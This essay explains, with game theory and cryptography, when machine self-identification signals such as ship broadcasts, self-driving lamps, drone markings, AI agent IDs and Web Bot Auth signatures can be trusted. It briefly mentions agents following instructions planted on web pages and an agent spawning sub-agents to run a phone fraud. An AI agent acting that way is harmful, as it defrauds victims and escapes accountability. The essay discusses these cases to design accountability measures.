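# Can Machine Self-Identification Signals Be Trusted by Adversaries?

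## Self-identification signals and what makes one believable

A self-identification signal, or declaration, is a message or mark by which a machine states its kind, operator, legal status or behaviour. Merchant ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Aircraft carry tail numbers, many web crawlers send a name with each page request, and researchers have proposed identifiers for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on someone's behalf. Such signals work well among parties who want the same thing. An airline pilot and an air traffic controller both want to avoid a collision, so neither gains from a false call sign. Problems arise when the sender or receiver is an adversary, meaning one whose interests conflict with the other side's, such as an enemy force, a firm evading sanctions, or a website owner who wants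 to keep bots out.

Suppose a warship in a contested strait at night detects a small vessel on radar, eight nautical miles away and closing at fifteen knots. According to a radio message from the vessel, it is an uncrewed boat steered by its own software and run by a named relief organisation, and it is entitled to pass unharmed because it is carrying medical supplies to a port up the coast. A boat full of explosives could transmit the same message. The captain has about half an hour to decide how much to trust it. Lawmakers face the same problem with less urgency when they decide whether to require such messages at all if the people most worth identifying are the most likely to lie.

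### Four things a machine can declare

The message bundles four claims, and the captain would have to check each of them differently.

Kind, meaning whether a human or a machine is acting, is often the hardest to see from outside. A boat under remote control may leave the same wake as one steering itself, and a person and an AI may type the same sentence. Physical inspection can show which kind of boat it is, if someone can get aboard. Declarations of kind can also contain very little information. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), a proposal for making the use of AI agents easier to trace, allows for identifiers that specify a particular agent, but also for ones that indicate only that some agent took part.

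The operator is the person, company or state that runs the machine and has to answer for it. A stranger can check who the operator is by looking up a registry entry or telephoning the relief organisation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares an agent ID, an identifier attached to a running AI agent, with aircraft tail numbers and business registration numbers. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) ties the ID to a single instance, such as one chat session, much as a registration identifies one particular Boeing 747. The ID is useful to a stranger only if it can be traced to the operator.

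To judge the boat's legal status, the captain needs to know whether a competent authority granted it protection and whether its present cargo and conduct are consistent with that protection. A radio message can claim that both conditions are met, but it doesn't prove that they are.

Radar and cameras can observe what a machine is doing, but not what it intends to do, because there is nothing to observe yet. Joel Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) treats talk about intentions separately from talk about hidden facts. It cites Robert Aumann's argument that even two players who would both gain from the same outcome cannot rely on cheap talk (announcements that don't directly affect payoffs) to reach it.

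Verifying one claim does not verify the others. For example, a boat may really belong to a relief organisation and still be packed with explosives.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it takes the same resources whether it is true or false. In the formal definition, both sides' payoffs depend only on the facts and on what the receiver then does, not on the message itself. The message in the strait is cheap talk because transmitting it uses the same amount of electricity whether it is true or false.

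Sobel derives two results from the definition. First, there is always an equilibrium (a pattern of conduct that neither side gains by abandoning alone) in which nobody learns anything. The receiver ignores every message, and the sender, knowing this, has no reason to choose words carefully. Theorists call this babbling, and it can occur even when the two sides' interests are identical. The second result matters more for adversaries. Cheap talk can inform only if senders with different facts to report want different responses. If they all want the same response, they all send whichever words produce it. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) gives two cases in which every equilibrium is uninformative: a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and a sender who always wants the receiver to take the same action. The strait closely fits the second case, because both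 a relief organisation and an attacker sending a boat toward the warship would want the captain to hold fire.

Cheap talk carries some information when the interests of the sender and receiver partly conflict. In the standard version of the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the sender knows a number and the receiver picks an action. Both want a higher action when the number is higher, but the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver would choose. The paper shows that the sender then reports only a range containing the number.

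Suppose a drone operator tells an air traffic controller how wide a berth the drone needs. The true need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 kilometre. The controller wants to grant exactly that, the operator always wants 0.1 kilometres more, and each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the berth granted and the one it wants. If the controller took exact figures at face value, the operator would add 0.1 to every one, the controller would learn to subtract it, and the figures would no longer have a definite meaning. The operator can still credibly use two words, "small" for needs below 0.3 and "large" for needs above. The controller then grants the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An operator whose drone needs exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either answer, so that operator is indifferent between the words, and any operator with a smaller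 need prefers "small". If the operator's bias grows to 0.25 kilometres, even the two-word code no longer conveys any information.

Crawford and Sobel also found, under further assumptions, that the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are more closely aligned. So it is a mistake to dismiss all declarations because they are easy to make. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) criticize economists for sometimes assuming that talk generally produces good outcomes and sometimes assuming that it is never credible. The credibility of an easily made declaration depends on how far the two sides' interests conflict, which can change overnight even if the equipment stays the same.

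### Costly signals and indices

The relief organisation needs a signal that an attacker would not copy. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) answers the equivalent question for job applicants. An employer cannot see how productive an applicant is but can see the applicant's education. The critical assumption is that education takes less money and effort for more productive applicants. Without that difference, all applicants would get the same amount of education, and the employer could not use it to judge their productivity.

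In his numerical example, members of Group I are worth 1 to the employer and members of Group II are worth 2. Education to level y costs a member of Group I y and a member of Group II y/2, and it doesn't affect productivity. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches some threshold y\* and 1 to everyone else. Group I gets no education if 1 > 2 − y\*, and Group II gets enough to reach the threshold if 2 − y\*/2 > 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly and confirms the employer's belief that applicants who reach it are worth 2 and the rest are worth 1.

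A costly signal is one that burdens the sender more when it is false. Expense alone is not enough. If the captain demanded a fee that relief organisations and attackers would both pay, the payment would not help her tell them apart.

The example also shows that demanding proof of identity from every machine can leave the honest majority worse off when liars are rare and do only modest harm. Suppose Group I makes up only a tenth of the applicants. Without signalling, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.9. With signalling, even at the lowest workable threshold, each member of Group II nets slightly less than 1.5 after the cost of the signal.

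Spence borrowed the terms "signal" and "index" from *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), by the political scientist Robert Jervis. Spence calls an observable characteristic a signal if its bearer can alter it and an index if not. In *Robert Jervis*, a profile from 2000, Snyder describes Jervis's indices as evidence "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake". Snyder also equates Jervis's signals with today's "cheap talk" and his indices with "costly signals". The match is loose, since Spence classes education as a signal even though it is costly, because the applicant chooses it.

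The distinction is also useful for machines. A radar return is an index, since a hull reflects radio waves whether or not its owner wants to be detected. A track that turns toward the warship after the captain has ordered the boat away is also an index. Indices are hard to fake, but not impossible. Snyder notes that Jervis examined how states manipulate them, and a small boat with the right metal reflectors can return the echo of a larger one.

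Some claims come with proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sets cheap-talk models beside models of "verifiable disclosure", in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. Sobel explains why silence is revealing in such a setting. The sender with the best facts proves them. The sender with the next-best facts must then speak up or be taken for something worse, and this continues until only the sender with the worst facts has nothing to gain by speaking. The argument assumes that every sender can prove its case and that all senders want the same treatment, and real machines often fail the first condition. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove skill by playing well but cannot prove a lack of it by playing badly. Similarly, an operator can demonstrate that a drone responds to remote commands but will struggle to show that it has no autonomous mode.

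### When lying pays

Most declarations cost almost nothing to transmit. Any expense arrives afterwards, if someone catches the liar. Sobel's example is the framed degree in a doctor's office, which patients can reasonably trust because a doctor who misrepresents her credentials faces large penalties. In its simplest form, a sender gains by lying when the gain exceeds the chance of detection times the penalty:

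G > p × L

Lying is profitable on average when G > pL, where G is what the sender gains from a successful lie, p is the probability of detection, and L is the loss that follows detection. A shipowner who stands to make $2 million by moving a cargo under a false identity, and who risks a $10 million fine, profits from lying whenever the chance of detection is below 20 per cent. Doubling either the fine or the chance of detection doubles the expected loss. The formula assumes that the liar keeps the gain even when caught. If detection comes early enough to prevent the gain, lying is profitable only when (1 − p)G > pL, and the shipowner's break-even point drops to about 17 per cent.

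The product p × L plays the same role as Spence's education costs because it falls mainly on liars, so enforcement can turn cheap talk into a costly signal. But L has to be a penalty that someone can impose. A shipping company has assets that a court can seize. The crew behind an explosive boat may expect to destroy the witnesses or to stay out of reach of any court, so for them L may be close to zero whatever penalty the statute sets.

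### What a receiver should believe

For the captain the question is one of proportions. Let q be the share of honest senders, all of whom send the signal, and let r be the share of the others who send the same signal. After receiving it, her belief that the sender is honest should be

q / (q + (1 − q)r)

This is Bayes' rule for two kinds of sender; Sobel gives the general form for any number of kinds.

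Suppose q = 0.9 and r = 0.5. Of 1,000 vessels, 900 are honest and broadcast, and 50 of the remaining 100 broadcast the same thing. The captain would hear 950 messages, 900 of them true, so her belief should be about 0.95. If instead q = 0.5 and r = 0.9, there are 500 honest broadcasts and 450 false ones. She would hear the same radio traffic as before, 950 messages, but her belief should be only about 0.53.

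The signal accounts for less of her confidence in the first strait than it seems to, raising it only from 0.90 to 0.95. It multiplies the odds of honesty by 1/r, which is 2 in the first strait and about 1.1 in the second. She learns nothing from the signal if every liar sends it (r = 1), and can be certain of honesty if no liar can or will send it (r = 0).

The value of r also rises as receivers come to trust the signal. It is roughly the share of dishonest senders for whom G exceeds p × L, and G grows with trust because a lie gains the sender more when it is believed. Spence described the same feedback loop among employers, whose beliefs last only if the behaviour they encourage keeps confirming them. Figures from peaceful traffic are therefore a poor guide to a strait where an enemy has begun to exploit the captain's trust.

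How the receiver should act on the probability that a message is true depends on the stakes. At 0.95, about one message in twenty is false. A publisher might admit crawlers at that error rate, but a captain might not accept the same risk that an approaching boat carries a bomb.

### Three failures, and what a signature can fix

A sender can send a false signal under its own name, as when a relief organisation's boat identifies itself as a relief boat while carrying rockets. Someone can forge a signal in another's name, as when attackers broadcast the organisation's identity from their own boat. A receiver can also miss a true signal because an antenna has failed, or misread it because a tired operator has matched it to the wrong blip.

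Penalties and observation help against false signals from real senders, better equipment and training help against missed signals, and authentication helps against forgery. Authentication proves that a message came from the holder of a particular key, usually by means of a digital signature. The operator's computer generates two very long, mathematically linked numbers. The operator keeps one, the private key, secret and publishes the other, the public key. To sign a message, the computer puts the message and the private key through a fixed calculation and sends the result with the message. The receiver's computer then runs a second calculation on the message, the signature and the public key. This check succeeds only if the private key signed exactly that message, so changing even one digit of the boat's position makes it fail. If the scheme is sound, nobody can feasibly work out the private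 key from the public one, so anyone can check a signature but only the keyholder can make one. With a shared password, anyone who can check it can also use it to impersonate the sender.

The captain still has to learn whose key it is. The usual way is a certificate, in which some authority signs a statement that a given public key belongs to a given organisation. She then has to decide whether she trusts the authority, and one side in a war may have little reason to trust the other side's registry. Certificates can also be narrow in what they cover. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes a scheme in which the service that manages identities in an agent's home domain can attest that the agent exists within that domain, but this doesn't show that the agent will behave well.

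Even sound cryptography leaves two gaps. An attacker can record a signed message and replay it later, so careful designs add a time stamp or make the sender sign a fresh challenge. An attacker can also steal the key, or the device that holds it, and use it on another vessel. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that IDs could be stolen or otherwise compromised.

Most importantly, a signature can be valid even when the signed statement is false. The relief organisation could sign "medical supplies only" for a hold full of rockets, and every check would pass. The signature does help afterwards, because it ties the lie to a key whose owner will find it hard to deny having signed. This makes the penalty L easier to impose on anyone a court can reach.

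Strict checking also rejects some honest signals, such as one from an honest boat whose certificate lapsed yesterday. Some honest vessels may send no signal at all. In the strait where q = 0.9 and r = 0.5, if one honest vessel in ten has a broken radio, 90 honest vessels are silent, along with 50 others. About 64 per cent of silent vessels are then honest, so a captain who fired on silent vessels would mostly kill honest crews.

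### Three views and five points of dispute

One view is that the law should require machines to declare what they are, and make it an offence to declare falsely or not at all. Another is that a declaration should carry weight only when a signature ties it to a responsible party. Chan leans towards this view for AI, and considers IDs most warranted for systems that could have a large effect on the world, such as by making financial transactions or contacting real people. A third view puts sensors and observed conduct first, and accepts that many machines will not identify themselves, sometimes for good reason. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* lists among the drawbacks of IDs that attackers could use them to target particular agents and their users.

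The three part on five points:

- whether the ban on perfidy, the abuse of an enemy's trust in legal protection, makes a wartime declaration credible;
- whether receivers catch false declarations often enough to make lying a bad bet, with ship tracking as the test;
- what a receiver should conclude from a missing reply, a question that friendly-fire cases put in its harshest form;
- whether an enemy can verify a protective sign without having to trust the side that displays it;
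- whether bots and AI agents disclose themselves when disclosure costs them access or custom.

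## The case for making machines declare what they are

Nobody can see software from outside, so a rival navy may watch a patrol boat for hours without learning whether it steers itself. Supporters of declaration conclude that the owner has to announce what the machine is. Some want the law to compel the announcement, because if only some machines send a signal, observers can't tell what the others are.

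### Walsh's red flag

In 1865 the British Parliament required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag. In *Turing's Red Flag*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015) proposes a law for AI named after that rule. It would require designers to build autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and each system would have to identify itself at the start of any interaction. Walsh is summarizing the law's intent and leaves the exact definitions to lawyers and engineers. For now, he counts a system as autonomous if it has some freedom to act independently, as a car does when it chooses its own route to a destination someone else has set.

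Walsh's most detailed reasons concern traffic. A driver who knows that a car approaching a changing light is automated can expect it to stop. In fog she can follow it more closely, because its radar can detect a clear road ahead and it is less likely to brake suddenly. She can also expect it to wait its turn at a four-way junction and to slow down at a diversion while it works out where the road now goes. To make such cars recognizable, Walsh suggests distinctive plates, like those for learner drivers, or a flashing magenta light, along with a radio broadcast of position, speed and autonomy to nearby vehicles. He cites a Reuters report from June 2015 that a Google car had cut off another automated car, run by the supplier Delphi, on a Silicon Valley street. He argues that broadcasting location and intention would help prevent such incidents.

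These are predictions about automated cars that work well, and Walsh offers no measurements to support them. If the car in the fog brakes hard for a plastic bag, the driver who trusted the sign and moved closer is worse off as a result.

Walsh wants machines to declare themselves to other machines too. Someone who sends a bot to negotiate the price of a car would want the dealer to disclose whether the bot is dealing with a salesperson or another bot. He concedes that the original red flag law, which Parliament withdrew in 1896, restricted motor vehicles more than safety required, to the profit of the railways. But he defends the idea of a warning while a technology is new, and accepts that society may repeal his law once AI systems are commonplace. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) restates the proposal and raises the possibility of lanes that only automated vehicles may use. Such lanes would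 give a human driver stuck in traffic a reason to pose as a machine.

### Lamps for cars, lights for ships

Eleven years after Walsh's article, regulators are drafting rules for a light much like his, but turquoise instead of magenta. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto began fitting such lamps in 2022, according to Carscoops' *China Is Banning The Turquoise Self-Driving Lights That Were Never Actually Legal* (2026), and Mercedes-Benz followed a year later.

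In October 2026, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, published a draft rule on lights for self-driving cars. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* reports that the rule would let carmakers fit four to eight steady cyan lamps, which would light up only while the automated system is driving and nobody has to watch the road. Driverless cars without the lamps would remain legal. The public has 30 days to comment once the notice appears in the Federal Register, and NHTSA will then decide whether to make the rule final.

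A United Nations group on vehicle lighting has been working on an international regulation for marker lamps on vehicles with automated driving systems (ADS). Its records on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, show that in October 2025 experts from France and Japan supported lamps visible from every side to all road users, including pedestrians. The Japanese expert wanted the text ready by mid-2026. *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a set of draft specifications from the lighting experts' body GTB, would have made front and rear lamps mandatory. A September draft on GlobalAutoRegs instead sets rules only for vehicles that have the lamps, and tentatively lets countries prohibit them. In late November, a UN task force still had comments on the draft to address.

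China has the most experience with these lamps, and much of it is bad. Most of the country's car brands adopted them, including on many cars with only "Level 2" automation, which steer and control their speed but need a driver to watch the road throughout. The Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *官方定调L2级禁用小蓝灯* (2026) that the lamps led the public to misjudge how automated a car was. Carscoops noted that road users also complained of glare. From 27 July 2026 the authorities barred blue exterior lights on newly certified passenger cars, saying that an existing standard did not allow the colour, according to Gasgoo's *External Driver-Assistance Indicator Lights Banned for Failing to Meet China's National Standards* (2026). By then hundreds of thousands of cars already had the lamps.

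On 20 October the industry ministry published a draft that would allow the lamps again on stricter terms. Only cars with Level 3 automation or higher, which can drive without constant supervision at least some of the time, could carry them. Xinhua's *国标拟新增自动驾驶系统标志灯要求 L2及以下禁用* (2026) reported that all the lamps would have to turn on and off automatically with the system.

All of this happened without an adversary. The lamps could be lit whether or not the car was driving itself, and carmakers had a commercial reason to overstate, since a lamp makes an ordinary car look more advanced. The drafts address this by requiring the lamp to be wired to the driving system. GTB's specifications prohibit manual switching, and 快科技 reports that the Chinese draft does too. This prevents drivers from lying with the lamp, and although a manufacturer still could, a regulator can test its cars and refuse to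 certify them.

The drafts also stop short of what Walsh wanted. The American rule would leave the lamps optional, 快科技 describes the Chinese ones as optional too, and the UN group has not decided. Regulators have done more to forbid false declarations than to require true ones. Where the lamps are optional, a driver can learn something from a lit lamp but very little from an unlit one, because the car may be automated anyway.

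Ships have declared their condition by lights for much longer. Under the international collision regulations, a ship that cannot keep out of the way of others, perhaps because its steering has failed, shows two red lights at night, one above the other. Other crews believe the lights because a captain in normal traffic has little to gain from faking a breakdown. The regulations have no signal for a ship with nobody aboard. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has been developing a code for autonomous ships. Under the timetable it set in 2025, it would adopt a voluntary version in 2026 and bring a mandatory one into force in 2032. A signal for uncrewed ships would fit the tradition of declaring a ship's condition, since a crew in trouble needs to know whether anyone on the nearest vessel can throw a rope.

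### Marking an opponent's machines

A robotaxi company and the driver behind its car both want to avoid a crash, but an honest declaration can still put the company at a disadvantage. If impatient drivers know that automated cars always give way at a junction, they can push in front of every one. Another of Walsh's examples is online poker, where most sites ban bots. A bot that announced itself would be removed from the game, so a disclosure law there would depend on someone catching the bots that didn't.

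War is an even harder case. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) recommended that every lethal autonomous system carry "a fixed distinctive sign recognizable at a distance". The phrase comes from the Third Geneva Convention, which makes such a sign one of the conditions for treating captured militia members as prisoners of war. The paper also recommended that every autonomous robot have a registered custodian.

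Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American scholars of military technology, gave a fuller strategic argument in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security. They were concerned with encounters short of war, and rival states' drones had already been involved in incidents in places such as the East China Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. A human officer can follow an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous craft follows its programming even when the rules no longer fit the situation, and nobody can call it back if it has lost its communications link. When such a craft opens fire, the other side has to guess whether the leaders of the state that sent it intended the attack.

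Markings could make the guess easier. Horowitz and Scharre suggest paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts that would show how autonomous a craft is. States could also reserve certain types of craft for certain behaviour, much as only some aircraft can carry nuclear weapons. If the captain in the strait from the previous section knew that the approaching boat steered itself, she would treat an unanswered radio call as weaker evidence of hostile intent, and she might try moving out of its path before firing.

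The paper compares markings to a fighter pilot's habit of tipping a wing to show an adversary the missiles underneath. A pilot can only show missiles the plane is carrying, but autonomy isn't visible, so a military has to add a marking and can as easily put it on a boat that isn't autonomous. Horowitz and Scharre recognize this problem, writing that believable markings would require strong incentives to signal truthfully and few to deceive, which "would be challenging". They offer markings, like their other measures, as ideas for further study and do not specifically advocate them.

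An honest marking is useful because the captain responds to it with patience, but an attacker would have a reason to exploit that patience. A navy could mark a remotely piloted boat as autonomous, ram a rival's ship with it and blame the software. It could also leave an autonomous boat unmarked, so that the rival takes every swerve for a deliberate threat.

### What would "autonomous" mean?

Even an honest marking might mislead. Horowitz and Scharre point out that "levels of autonomy" are often murky, especially for systems with several modes of operation. A drone might navigate by itself all day, ask a human before it fires, and switch to a preset plan when an enemy jams its radio link. Any single label would be wrong for part of the mission. People have misunderstood automated systems they were operating themselves, and the paper's references for this include the 2009 crash of Air France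 flight 447. Outside observers would be even more likely to misunderstand them. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as ambiguity. With the Chinese lamps, for example, a pedestrian who thought a lit Level 2 car was driving itself might step out, believing its computer was monitoring the road, when that was still the job of a driver who might be looking at a phone.

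Car regulators have partly solved this problem by signalling one fact instead of a whole scale. A cyan lamp under the American draft would mean that nobody has to watch the road. A useful military signal would have to be equally narrow, such as "no human can recall this craft at present" or "this craft will fire only if fired upon", either of which the captain could act on.

Owners also have the most reason to withhold or falsify narrow statements. Admitting that nobody can recall the craft tells an enemy that its jamming works. A promise to fire only in response lets an enemy approach safely, and a craft programmed to strike first would gain most from making the same promise. The objection therefore defeats a label such as "highly autonomous", but better wording would not solve the problem of deception.

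### Rules that enforce themselves

Horowitz and Scharre also propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", which would govern how machines behave as well as what states disclose about them. One model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, gave the two navies ways to communicate about ship movements and the presence of submarines, and set up regular consultations. An older model is maritime prize law, which began in the twelfth century. Warships and privateers (private ships with a licence to attack enemy trade) operated largely on their own at sea, so states needed rules that would work without supervision. Prize law covered which ships a captain could attack, how ships had to mark themselves, when a captain could use force or seize cargo, and how to keep crews safe.

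The new agreement could include notice of deployments in disputed areas and a hotline for incidents. Its main advantage over markings is that other states could check compliance by watching how drones behave. If drones had to stay 500 metres from foreign warships, a radar operator could see whether a drone obeyed without knowing anything about its code.

Without a treaty, a state could announce how its machines will behave. In the paper's example, it declares that its autonomous ship will return fire if attacked. Horowitz and Scharre liken such announcements to telling other motorists that you will drive on the right and suggesting they do the same. The announcement works if both sides want to avoid a collision. Horowitz and Scharre doubt some other announcements, such as a claim that a machine will start a war automatically and no leader could stop it.

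Ideally, the rules would enforce themselves because breaking them would hurt the violator. The paper's examples are the bans on perfidy and on giving "no quarter", meaning refusing to take prisoners. Soldiers who expect to die if they surrender will fight to the end, so an army that kills its prisoners makes its own battles harder. Self-enforcement partly makes up for the lack of a court that could fine a navy in wartime, because the enemy can punish a false signal by refusing to believe the next one.

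Such rules can fail when technology makes them more dangerous to obey. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of submarines in the First World War. To comply with prize law, a submarine had to surface, where its target or an escort could attack it. Submarines were very effective at sinking ships without warning, and attempts to regulate them did not prevent unrestricted submarine warfare. A drone that depends on stealth would also have to choose between obeying the law and staying hidden if the law required it to carry a light or broadcast its position.

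Agreements between rivals have a mixed record. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents between their ships and aircraft continued. India and China fought along their Himalayan border in 2020 despite several agreements, though Horowitz and Scharre think those agreements probably reduced the death toll, because both sides generally avoided using firearms. This is encouraging for rules between opponents, but a rule against firearms is unusually easy to check because everyone nearby can hear a shot.

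Horowitz (2026) again recommends an autonomous incidents agreement in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, but the new version is more modest. It would be a forum in which states notify each other and share information about the systems they deploy, and it no longer includes paint, lights or flags. He credits the 1972 agreement with reducing the risk of accidental conflict only "mildly", and expects a successor to work best in peacetime. He writes that some uncertainty about a system's level of autonomy would always remain, because nobody can observe it directly.

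A calculation shows why peacetime matters. Suppose each month in which two navies believe each other's signals is worth v to each in avoided scares, and the chance of peace lasting another month is always d. A navy that lies gains G once. With probability p, the other side finds out and never believes it again, so the liar loses all the later months of trust, worth v × d/(1 − d) on average. If p is one half and d is 0.99, a navy benefits from lying only when G is worth more than about 50 months of trust. If war within the month is as likely as not, d falls to 0.5 and the threshold drops to half a month. G will probably have risen by then too, because surprise is worth more just before a war.

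## The case for signed identities tied to a responsible party

The threat of losing trust deters a navy from lying only if its rivals can tell who lied. They often can, because there are only a handful of navies. On the internet, anyone can send a message under any name, so a liar can return under a new one. Supporters of signed identities would therefore trust a declaration only if its signature leads to someone others can fine, sue or shut out.

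### What an agent ID contains

An ID in Chan's proposal has two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string, such as a code for the AI system followed by a code for one instance of it. The attributes are other information a stranger might want, such as the name of the deployer (the company running the system for its users), a description of the system, its test results, or a record of past incidents. They can also include links to the agent that created this one and to any agents it has created.

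The ID attaches to an instance, roughly one user's conversation, because the same model can behave very differently from one conversation to the next. The model's name alone would not distinguish a conversation where a user asks for a hotel booking from one where a user asks for help with a fraud, or one where the agent reads instructions that an attacker has planted on a web page.

Chan describes a telephone scam in which a user tells an agent to defraud people, and the agent creates sub-agents, perhaps through several AI companies, to make the calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the AI companies and follow the links from the sub-agents back to the original agent and its user. Chan admits that the police could probably find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time. A careful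 fraudster could also use an AI company that issues no IDs, or run a model at home. To prevent this, the phone company would have to refuse service to agents without IDs.

Where presenting an ID is voluntary, Chan expects pressure to do so from the other side of the transaction. Governments could make banks collect IDs before an agent moves a large sum. Online services could limit how fast unidentified visitors make requests, and large companies could avoid dealing with unidentified agents. Chan cites HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, as a precedent. It became normal without central enforcement after browsers began warning users about sites that lacked it. But Chan recommends only limited experiments, in which agents without IDs could still use services.

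Before relying on an ID, a reader has to be sure of four things: nobody altered it in transit, the named author issued it, it belongs to this instance, and the author is trustworthy. Encryption and signatures can deal with the first three. Chan sets aside the fourth, along with the accuracy of the attributes. Even a well-meaning author can get the attributes wrong. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it, so a genuine ID could have pointed to an outdated description. An adversary may also falsify the attributes.

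Chan lists other problems. The holder of an ID can lend it, or pass on what they obtained with it, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. If an attacker uses someone else's ID, investigators who rely on it too heavily may accuse an innocent person who lacks the expertise to show what went wrong. IDs can also expose people's activities, especially if a government forces a deployer to reveal which user is behind an agent.

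### Acting on someone else's authority

A bank that receives a payment request from an agent needs to know whose agent it is and what that person has allowed it to do. People often give the agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute, warns that this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable, because the agent can impersonate the user. An online shop may be unable to tell the agent from its customer, which is part of the dispute in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, covered in a later section. Many agents instead use fixed access keys, which work for anyone who copies them.

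Delegation lets a customer authorize an agent without sharing her password. She logs in to the bank and approves certain permissions, and the bank gives the agent a token, a temporary credential that records those permissions. Many phone apps already get access to people's calendars this way, through a standard called OAuth. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) extends OAuth with linked credentials for the user, the agent and the user's grant of authority. If a customer allows her agent to pay bills of up to $200 until Friday, the bank can refuse a transfer of $5,000 whatever the agent claims, and its records will show that the agent made the request on her behalf.

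Permission is harder to manage when an agent's next step is unpredictable. The agent can ask the user each time, but NIST warns that people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. Their approval then no longer shows that they meant to authorize a payment.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. But the project would cover only agents that businesses run on systems they control, leaving external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. It would therefore start with cases where the agent and the party checking it usually belong to the same organization.

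Other efforts are also at an early stage. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that US government agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, says that identifying agents was a recurring theme at a recent San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. She asks why people want to identify agents and what identifying them would mean for the people they act for.

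### Web Bot Auth, step by step

The IETF has a working group on the narrower problem of how a website can recognize an automated visitor it has no prior arrangement with. Its draft standard is known as Web Bot Auth. Meunier (2025) introduced two early drafts to the IETF's HTTP group in May 2025. The working group's version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), dates from September 2026. Meunier works at the network company Cloudflare and Major at Google.

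Most bots that identify themselves send a name, called a User-Agent string, or publish a list of the internet addresses they use. Anyone can copy the name. The addresses often belong to a cloud company that rents them out, so they may not show which customer is running the bot. A bot could instead agree on a password with every website, but that isn't practical if it visits millions of them.

Suppose the relief organisation from the first section wants an agent to check a port's website for berth closures. The organisation owns the domain relief.example, and the port owns port.example. Under the draft, the exchange would go like this:

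1. The organisation generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It publishes the public key in a file, called a key directory, at a standard location on relief.example.
3. When the agent requests a page, it adds a line called Signature-Agent, which gives relief.example as the place to find the key.
4. It adds a second line, Signature-Input, which lists the parts of the request it is signing, the times at which the signature begins and expires, and a fingerprint of the key.
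5. It signs those parts with the private key and puts the result in a third line, Signature.
6. The port's server fetches the key directory over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a current copy. It finds the key with the right fingerprint and checks the signature and the times.

In simplified form, with the technical notation removed, the request might look like this:

```
GET /berths
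Host: port.example
Signature-Agent: relief.example
Signature-Input: signed parts: host, path, signature-agent
                 created: 12:00    expires: 12:05
                 key: K7f3         tag: web-bot-auth
Signature: 9mQx...
```

The path is the part of the address after the site's name, here /berths. If someone intercepts the request and changes the path to /admin, the check fails because the agent signed the original path. The check also fails if the request arrives at 12:06. An impostor could put relief.example in the third line and sign with a different key, but the port's server wouldn't find that key in the organisation's directory.

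A server could still be fooled if it carelessly kept every key it had fetched in a single list, without recording which site had published each one. An attacker could get a key onto the list by visiting under the name attacker.example, then use the same key to sign a request that names relief.example. The server would find the key, confirm the signature and attribute the request to the relief organisation. The organisation could not detect this, because the server would never have contacted its directory. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to look up the site and the key as a pair.

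The draft distinguishes a signature that fails the check from one the server cannot check, perhaps because the key directory is offline. If the organisation's web host goes down, many sites at once may be unable to verify its honest agent. Meunier and Major advise websites to treat a request with an uncheckable signature as neither trusted nor proven false.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at relief.example signed those parts of the request. Suppose the port receives 1,000 requests in the name of the relief organisation's agent, and only 300 are genuine. Going by the name alone, the port should put the chance that any one is genuine at 30 per cent. If the agent signs every request and nobody has stolen its key, the port can use the signatures to pick out the 300 and reject the rest.

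The port still has to find out whether relief.example belongs to the organisation it has heard of. An impostor could register relief-aid.example, publish a key there and send valid signatures. According to the draft, a signature doesn't show who operates the agent or whether it is harmless. The protocol also doesn't link a domain to a legally responsible person or company, and some owners register domains through services that conceal their names. Verified company identities might help fill this gap. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) includes GLEIF, which oversees a worldwide system of company identification codes, among the organisations working on ways to verify agents.

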